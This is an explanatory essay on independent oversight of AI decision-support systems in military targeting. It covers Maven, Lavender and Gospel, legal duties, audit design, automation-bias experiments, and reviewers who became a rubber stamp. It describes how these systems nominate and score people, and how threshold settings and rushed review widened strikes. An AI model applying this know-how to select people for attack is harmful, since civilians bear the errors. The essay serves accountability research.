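# Independent Oversight of Military AI in Targeting Decisions

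## How AI is used to choose military targets

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, choose a weapon, carry out the strike and check the result. Artificial intelligence now does part of this work. Software searches satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted messages and old intelligence files, and flags people or objects that might be lawful targets for officers to approve or reject. Software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for people to decide on is usually called an AI decision-support system. US forces used one called Maven in the 2026 war on Iran, and Israeli forces reportedly used several in Gaza, including Lavender and Gospel.

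Under proposals for independent oversight, outside auditors would examine AI targeting systems and the people who work with them. How much the auditors could add depends on where the software is used in planning an attack and which checks already apply to it.

### The targeting cycle

Each military has its own doctrine for choosing targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense several published doctrines into a cycle of four phases: setting aims, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the outcome.

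The targeting cycle begins when commanders set an aim, such as stopping missile launches from a stretch of coast. AI has little part in this step. Blanchard and Bruun call its use at this level more an aspiration than a reality, although wargames that use AI may indirectly shape commanders' aims.

Most of the software is used to identify targets. For example, a drone films a coast road, and an image-recognition model that has learned patterns from many labelled pictures of vehicles checks each frame and draws a box around anything that resembles a launcher. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, so other software combines it with further evidence about the same place, such as a radar return, an intercepted radio call or a sighting from the previous week. Specialists call this data fusion. If the evidence looks strong enough, an analyst or the system nominates the vehicle, which means putting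 it forward as a possible target for someone to approve. Software may also rank the nominations, which determines what a busy officer looks at first.

Staff then match the target with a weapon. Software can list the aircraft and missile units within reach and compare them. A smaller bomb or a different hour may spare nearby civilians, and planners have to estimate civilian harm before they strike. Blanchard and Bruun cite reported use of AI to nominate and rank targets, but they mention AI-assisted harm estimates, built for instance on maps of critical infrastructure, only as a possibility that commentators have raised.

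Software can nominate people as well as trucks, using data other than images. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that analysed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network. It scored each person on how closely their calls and travel resembled those of a courier for a terrorist group. The score is based on correlation, so a taxi driver with a similar travel pattern might also score highly. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that the scores were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

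During the mission, software can track a moving vehicle or alert operators when a chosen person's phone reaches a given place. Afterwards, it can help analysts use new imagery to judge the damage, and a target that survived may go back on the list. The phases overlap, so an officer may be approving one strike while analysts reopen the file on another.

Intelligence staff do an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work, according to research cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues. When someone with approval authority receives a target nomination, other people and software have already determined most of the information that person sees.

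*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that militaries have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, and that the early ones followed decision trees experts wrote by hand. Such a program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It gives the same answer every time, and an officer can check the calculation on paper. A machine-learning model, by contrast, learns patterns from examples. Nobody wrote the rule by which it classifies one vehicle as a launcher and another as a lorry, so an officer has no calculation to check and can only judge how far to trust the model by comparing many of its outputs with the truth.

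### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 because the US military had far more drone video than people to watch it. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for tiny anomalies in the footage. Google supplied early technology and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over building the screen that would show everything together.

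The first field trials of Project Maven's software, in Somalia, went badly, according to Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project and was interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The model processed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked almost everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust how the labels appeared. Eventually the model detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

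This led to a product called the Maven Smart System, usually known as Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public account, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The system combines many streams of intelligence on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Recognition models from elsewhere in the Maven programme label objects in live video, and each possible target appears inside a yellow box. A user selects one, sees which aircraft or other weapons are near, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same platform. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that in Iran, Maven also generated courses of action for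 strike units, down to the direction of attack and the munitions.

Before Maven, people moved information between separate programs by hand. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those programs, according to the Pentagon's AI chief as quoted by Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. This is convenient, but a mistake on the shared map reaches everyone who works from it. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a senior official told Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a status that Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes as a source of stable funding.

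Large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary prose, came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks, and Claude later supplied Maven's language functions. According to CSIS, these functions let an analyst ask questions about uploaded documents or build an assistant for a recurring task. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from the image models, find patterns over time and suggest courses of action. An analyst can check an image model's label against the picture, but cannot use a single picture to confirm or refute a language model's interpretation of what the enemy intends.

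An unnamed official quoted in Manson's book says language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Outsiders cannot check this claim. Defence users did use language models heavily during the air campaign against Iran, going through 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to Breaking Defense (2026), but it is unclear from this total how much was for targeting and how much for paperwork.

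By early October 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief told an interviewer the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, though Palantir is a supplier to the military. Two language models can draw different conclusions from the same files, so a test of Maven from before the switch may be a poor guide to how it performs afterwards.

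CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it offers measure speed, staffing and scale, not rigor or judgment. In the best-known example, an Army corps used Maven to do with about 20 people what took some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats this comparison. It probably overstates the software's benefit because it compares an exercise with a real war. Even if the true reduction is smaller, far fewer people now look at each target before it is approved.

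### Advice and autonomy

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, while a decision-support system only gives advice. Blanchard and Bruun explain how this difference affects civilians. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it attacks the farmer unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

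Diplomats working on military AI have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. These weapons are the subject of the main international forum, a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular arms. One reason for this focus is that a machine that chooses its own victims is a vivid example. Another is that software that only advises seemed to leave the safeguard of a human decision in place. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus on the final stage of targeting has overshadowed uses of AI that may influence the use of force more.

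A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot proceed until a person acts, for example by approving a strike. A human is "on the loop" when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Patriot air-defence system can work either way. In manual mode, an operator must decide to fire. In auto-fire mode, the system engages targets by itself, and an operator who supervises it is on the loop.

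The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not describe how good the person's decision is. An officer is in the loop whether they have ten seconds and one yellow box or an afternoon and a full file. Nadibaidze and colleagues, drawing on research on autonomy in weapons, also find that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. The problem is worse when several programs feed one another and the officer sees only the last of them. Blanchard and Bruun go further, writing that where operators passively approve whatever appears, people are in effect using a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon.

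Official assurances tend to emphasize that a human makes the final decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026. Manson told Hendrix that US policy is looser than the familiar promise of a human in the loop, since it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Maven's developers saw six points in their decision loop at which a human took part. In Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike, so Cooper's statement can be true even as people take less part in the steps leading up to that decision.

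### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to a strike whether or not it involved software. Three of its duties govern the choice of a target, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out in detail. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the core of all three duties also binds states as customary law.

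The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even when an object is correctly labeled a truck, the lawfulness of striking it therefore depends on whose truck it is and what it is doing that day.

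The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Software may help predict how many people will be in a building at noon, but no formula converts those lives into units of military advantage, so the commander must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

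The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A staff with 179 data sources on one map can check more than its predecessors could, but if commanders spend the time AI saves on additional targets, each target gets less checking than the tools allow.

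These duties fall on states and on the individuals who plan, order and carry out attacks. According to Blanchard and Bruun, states broadly agree that nobody can transfer this responsibility to a machine. But responsibility is hard to trace, because even the model's makers may not understand its reasoning, and because the outcome reflects choices by designers, data labellers, analysts and commanders, each of whom saw only part of the process. The law also judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who relies in good faith on a convincing but false target nomination may therefore have broken no rule, even if the attack kills civilians.

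### What an audit is

Several kinds of check on targeting already exist, but none does an auditor's work. In the coast road example, the recognition model might often mistake water tankers for the fuel trucks that serve missile launchers, and the analysts who review its labels might be so short of time that they approve most of them with little scrutiny.

Engineers who test the software before anyone uses it will find the fault if their test pictures happen to include water tankers in that sort of terrain, but they will learn little about the analysts, who may not have joined the unit yet.

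A legal review comes at about the same stage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states party to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A program that recognises trucks can clearly be used lawfully, so reviewers would probably approve it, perhaps with conditions. Whether such a program requires review is also unsettled. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the duty clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is much less clear that it covers decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it covers both systems built into weapons and those that influence how forces use weapons.

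Criminal investigators examine a strike after it happens to determine whether a particular person committed a crime, which for most war crimes requires proving some form of intent or knowledge. An analyst who honestly believed the model's incorrect label had neither, so the investigators are right to close the case, even though the model still mislabels tankers as fuel trucks.

Legislators and ministers are responsible for political oversight. They control money and law, which gives them more power than any auditor would have, but they depend on what the military tells them. For example, Stanley's written statement to the House subcommittee reported upwards of 13,000 targets struck, a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data use. He gave no error rate, no count of rejected nominations and no figure for civilian harm, and he wrote that "the question now is not whether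 it works". The public has even less information. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that, after President Trump ordered a rebrand of the Pentagon's AI office, experts urged it to publish the kind of information it used to supply.

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. In the coast road case, auditors would sample the nominations, including those that led to no strike and those that nobody complained about. They would compare the labels with the best evidence now available and find the tankers. They would also examine what the analysts had on their screens, how long they took and how often they overruled the software. Auditors can begin without a suspect or a scandal, and they can return when a supplier changes the model. An auditor is independent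 if those being audited do not control its appointment, budget, access or findings.

The argument for auditing targeting software and its users together is that more accurate software can still lead to more wrongly approved strikes if reviewers trust it too much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, and wary reviewers catch 80 of them, so 20 are approved. The supplier then delivers a model that makes half as many errors, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 10 of the 50, so 40 are approved. A technical test would show a large improvement even though the number of wrongly approved strikes had doubled. These figures are invented, but Stanley's own history of Maven supports examining the software and its users together. He told the subcommittee that the real breakthrough was building the technology around how people make decisions under pressure, since even the best image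 models achieve nothing in a broken workflow. If the military gain comes from how people and software work together, errors can arise there too. The idea under study is an outside body with the access to examine both at once.

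## Automation bias among military users of AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists were studying it in airline cockpits by the 1990s, and the EU's AI Act now requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of it. It is the only psychological bias the Act names (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The Act excludes systems built solely for military use, but the people who use those systems are prone to the same bias.

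Relying on software is automation bias only when a person trusts it more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose an analyst working alone classifies 80 per cent of trucks correctly and the software classifies 95 per cent correctly. Following the software whenever the two disagree is then justified, because the analyst will approve some wrong labels but make fewer mistakes than before. Trust becomes bias when the analyst accepts a label that other evidence on the screen contradicts, or keeps trusting the software on water tankers after learning that it often confuses them with fuel trucks. A single wrong approval is therefore weak evidence of bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that to prove bias, someone has to know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. In war, the attacker may never find out who was in the truck.

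Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a strike on a water tanker because the software labelled it a fuel truck. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. If the software draws boxes only around vehicles, an analyst may overlook a family camped beside one of them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a fatal civilian case from 2016, in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. Omissions are harder to study afterwards because there is no faulty recommendation to examine.

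Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) uses "complacency" for reduced vigilance, where a person assumes that the machine is working and stops checking. It uses "automation bias" for giving the machine's answer too much weight against other information that is available or easy to find. Someone can be complacent for months without harm as long as the machine is right. Shortly before the 2016 crash, Tesla's president wrote after a test drive, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

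People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgment. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer warning of incoming American missiles, and he was right. Had the missiles been real, the same disbelief would have been disastrous. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means matching trust in a system to how likely it is to be right. Telling people to be more sceptical in general does not achieve this, because they may reject more good advice along with the bad.

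### Why more accurate software can make it worse

Coco summarises experiments that compared people doing a task with and without an automated aid. People with the aid did better when it worked, but when it made a mistake they did worse than people without one, even though they were free to ignore it.

Coco gives several reasons why a more reliable machine makes automation bias more likely. A long run of correct answers creates a false sense of security. Skills fade when people seldom use them. People also trust a machine more when it leaves them less to do, and a heavy workload adds to the effect.

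A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), who quote the review in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. But consistency may matter as much, because people whose aid varied had seen it fail, and this may have kept them alert.

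The earlier example of 1,000 nominations, in which a more accurate model led to more wrong approvals, is one case of a general rule. If the software is wrong about a share *e* of *N* nominations, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then

wrong approvals = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Halving the software's error rate reduces wrong approvals unless the share of errors that reviewers miss at least doubles. The danger of losing the improvement this way is greatest where human review was working well. If reviewers who caught 90 per cent of errors start catching only 80 per cent, the share they miss doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, which cancels the improvement. Reviewers who catch only 20 per cent already miss 80 per cent, which cannot double, so the same improvement in the software is bound to reduce wrong approvals.

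People can sensibly check software somewhat less as it improves, because checking takes time and finds fewer mistakes. This becomes a problem when they check less than the remaining errors justify, or stop checking where the software is weak.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how trust in automation can build up across an organisation. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a British military aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the classification, but they fired, and both airmen died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita connect that year's Patriot accidents to the system's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, to Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default, and to training built on rote drills. In some of the accidents the system was not in automatic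 mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. Automation bias was only one cause. A Pentagon advisory board also found fault with the displays, the software and the operating procedures.

### A survey of 9,000 adults

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how ordinary people respond to advice in a simple military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The results describe attitudes in 2022, before language models became widely familiar, although a journal published the final paper in 2024.

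Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten harder rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either seven or ten seconds to answer. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. In roughly one round in nine, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

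The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described both in the same words, either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. For AI advice, the rate varied with an index that Horowitz and Kahn built from people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with more background know when to question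 it.

The switching rate is weak evidence for that account because it counts correcting a mistake the same as abandoning a right answer. The most knowledgeable people also switched less often than the novices whom the paper calls averse, so on this measure alone they look even more averse. An appendix to the paper has better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of creating one rose from about 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. In this group at least, people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad.

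Participants also switched their answers more often in the harder rounds and when the survey said that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. They found a human analyst more persuasive than an algorithm when both were described as tested, but preferred the algorithm when neither had finished testing. Self-confidence also affected how often people switched. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

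A more basic problem with the survey is that participants did barely better than chance during practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser who has reportedly had extensive training. However they were described, the advisers were right only about half the time, and ten quick rounds gave people little chance to discover this. The survey therefore measures how people respond to a description of an adviser, and cannot show how an analyst would respond after watching the same software be right for six months.

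### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and the 236 who completed the survey earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the points in the course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

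| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Mean switching rate, without controls | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Switching rate in the paper's descriptive tables | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Switching when the adviser was described as tested | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Switching when the adviser was still in testing | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
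| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues discuss switching rates of 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for the public, which are simple averages not adjusted for differences between the groups. The paper's descriptive tables give rates about twice as high for switching after advice, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures. On either measure, the cadets changed their answers about three-fifths as often as the public.

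Kahn and colleagues counted how often people followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for a person to check the answer. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent), but both totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, from a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. Cadets did much better than the public, but they still sometimes followed wrong advice that they could have checked against the picture.

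Whether the adviser was human made little difference to the cadets, but they switched their answers almost twice as often when it was described as fully tested. The public scarcely reacted to the description. In the experiment, the supposedly tested advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the description did not indicate how accurate an adviser was. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but that would be true only if the description were accurate. Officers who trust software because it has passed its tests are relying on whoever ran the tests and reported the results.

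The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not also protect them from algorithm aversion. The figure is doubtful, because only about half the trials had correct advice, so 45 per cent would mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues say they counted cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total is close to the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice. (For the public, 702 people with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine makes 1,560 trials, against 1,592 reported.) If they did count all those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was right, who received AI advice that agreed with it, and who had no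 reason to change it. The experiment would then show little about aversion. The same problem would make the figures for following wrong advice too low, probably more so for the public, who made more mistakes of their own, so the cadets' advantage would remain.

The reason for that advantage is unclear. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the cadets scored much higher than the public on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25). They were also less likely to believe that AI is more accurate than people. But when Kahn and colleagues included AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores in their model, only being a cadet predicted whether people followed wrong advice. The academy may select careful people, or cadets may have taken a survey from their own course more seriously than members of the public took one from a polling company. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they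 cannot prove that training made the difference.

The groups were surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but how people treat advice from an AI may depend on it. The cadets also all came from one academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries.

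The larger limitation is that the study tested cadets rather than working operators. The median cadet spent 12 minutes on the survey, and wrong answers had no consequences. Real stakes might make an officer more careful, or more reluctant to overrule a system that everyone else trusts. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The results are good evidence that future officers need not be more gullible than civilians, but they do not establish how often a targeting officer approves a false nomination.

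### USS Vincennes and the opposite error

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting small Iranian boats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's AEGIS combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles, had recorded the plane climbing steadily, but the crew told their captain it was descending towards them.

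The case often serves as the standard example of people rejecting a machine that was right, but the official record differs on what the machine got right. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give a similar account. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), however, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that AEGIS "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, which was a job for people. The system did have the correct altitude and a transponder code of the kind that civilian aircraft use.

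The mistaken identity seems to have begun with a different signal, a military transponder code that an operator on the Vincennes picked up soon after the airliner took off. Aircraft transponders send a code in reply to a radio query. The equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so the operator may still have been querying the airfield, which military planes also used. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says the code came from a plane on the ground. A sailor then looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

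Once the crew believed that an F-14 was coming, they fitted new information to that belief. One sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without looking at the console in front of him. He said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens that the captain was watching could not display altitude, and he had less than a minute for the final decision. Medical experts who assisted the investigators suggested that "scenario fulfilment", in which the mind rejects information that does not fit what it expects, could explain the crew's errors.

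Even the descent reports may have a more mundane explanation. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vincennes Incident*, examines whether the crew mixed up the computer's track numbers. The investigation's timeline shows that the airliner's number changed early in the flight, and that a British ship later used the old number for a warplane over the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who looked up the old number could have read the warplane's data correctly and mistaken it for the airliner's. The regional commander thought the last descent report might have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that it settled the decision.

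This case fits algorithm aversion only loosely, because nobody considered and rejected a recommendation from the computer. Accurate data were available, but the crew, under pressure, relied on one another instead. Teaching them to be more suspicious of automation would not have helped. They needed to look at the altitude, and the display made that harder than it should have been. The investigators recommended a redesign that would let the large screens show altitude.

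### Training, explanations and language models

Governments tend to respond to automation bias with training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for users to understand what their systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce the bias. This general understanding may not be enough. Coco cites experiments in which pilots relied too heavily on automated systems, such as engine-fire detectors, even after learning that the systems could fail.

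Warnings are also easy to ignore. After US investigators linked Autopilot crashes to driver misuse, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added more prominent alerts. Drivers received no training, only a written summary that they could skip. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita instead recommend qualification standards, under which people might have to requalify when a system changes. If a supplier replaced the model underlying a targeting system, the analysts would then need retraining and the software would need retesting. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act gives the supplier the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the product, under conditions that the supplier may not control.

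Practice probably affects people's behaviour more than instructions do. The Patriot crews reacted quickly, as they had been drilled to do. The Vincennes investigators wanted crews to train with simulated airliners mixed in among hostile aircraft, so that holding fire would sometimes be correct. Lyell and Coiera's finding about aids of varying accuracy is consistent with this, since people who have seen a system fail have a reason to keep checking it.

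The other common remedy is for software to explain its recommendation so that a person can judge the reasons. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the output. If a targeting screen highlights the two features behind the label "launcher", an analyst can check them at a glance. Three paragraphs of reasoning take longer to read than the picture takes to inspect, and a busy analyst will skip them or, worse, be reassured that they exist. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage critically and verify the output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding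 explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Language models make verification harder because their mistakes often look like competent work. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article and attributes it to a real author or journal, which makes the claim look checked. Similarly, an intelligence summary could contain a confident sentence about a commander's movements and cite an intercept that does not support it. An analyst could discover the error only by opening the intercept, a step the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

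Spatola's own research on civilian tasks suggests that the form of AI assistance also matters. He reports that people came to rely more on AI when it gave direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation, and that once this reliance became a habit, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. He summarises these results in an opinion article without giving figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. He also does not say that the assistants were language models, though most people ask language models for direct answers. He advises public agencies to test whether users can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it, because a check in the first week will not reveal a habit that takes months to form.

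## When human approval becomes a rubber stamp

Rubber-stamping is formal approval by a person who lacks the time, information, authority or motive to refuse. Even a reviewer with no automation bias can approve nearly every target under these conditions. Suppose an analyst knows that the software often confuses water tankers with fuel trucks, and she doubts its label on a nominated truck. She has only one cropped picture, in which the two types would look the same, and her orders are to reject a nomination only if the picture plainly contradicts the label. She therefore approves it. Her judgment is sound, so training on automation bias would not change her decision.

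Automation bias lies in a person's judgment, while rubber-stamping results from how the person's work is set up. Each can lead to the other. An officer who has approved 500 nominations with no means of checking them may come to believe that they were all correct, and commanders who trust the software too much may see no point in staffing a proper review. Both make reviewers catch fewer errors, so a count of wrong approvals does not show which is to blame. Training may reduce the bias, but ending rubber-stamping requires a change to the staffing, the procedure or the orders.

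### What a real check needs

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks that June, argues that the law of armed conflict assumes decision-makers have the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse and must not suffer for using it.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the target. A glance may be enough to identify a rocket launcher in an open field, but not to establish that a man belongs to an armed group. The reviewer also needs information that is independent of the software's conclusion, because a second screen that repeats the same score adds no evidence. A competent reviewer knows what the evidence shows and where the software tends to fail. Reviewers should also be able to send a nomination back for more evidence, since a reviewer who can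 only accept or reject may accept a doubtful case. Penalties for rejecting targets can be informal. If a commander praises the shift that produces the most targets, every rejection counts against the reviewer, even though the rules allow it.

Fully meeting one condition does not make up for failing to meet another. An officer who has an hour but can see only the software's score is hardly better able to judge a target than one who has a minute.

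Official assurances about human control tend to cover only the formal authority to decide. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, point out that in both the United States and Israel a person can formally veto every target that AI generates, but they argue that incentives, opaque software and lack of time make real control improbable. An article from the US National Defense University describes a similar drift, in which operators keep the authority to decide but the pace of operations leaves them less time to reflect. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Gaza.

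### Lavender and Gospel

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Gospel, a system that marks buildings the army says militants use, and Lavender, a system that marks people.

According to the officers, Lavender used data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to learn their characteristics, searched for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, says such a system could use characteristics such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The army set a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target.

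The choice of threshold matters as much as the quality of the model. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the number changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system marked police officers and civil defence workers. On days without enough targets, B. said, the army attacked at a lower threshold.

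In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to target a person at home had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior militant and find out where he lived and when he was there. About two weeks into this war, according to the officers, the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without this work. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, staff were to treat Lavender's identification much like an order and did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind it.

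For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman marked as a target was probably a mistake. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. said. He said he did dozens a day and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Staff then considered how many civilians the strike might kill.

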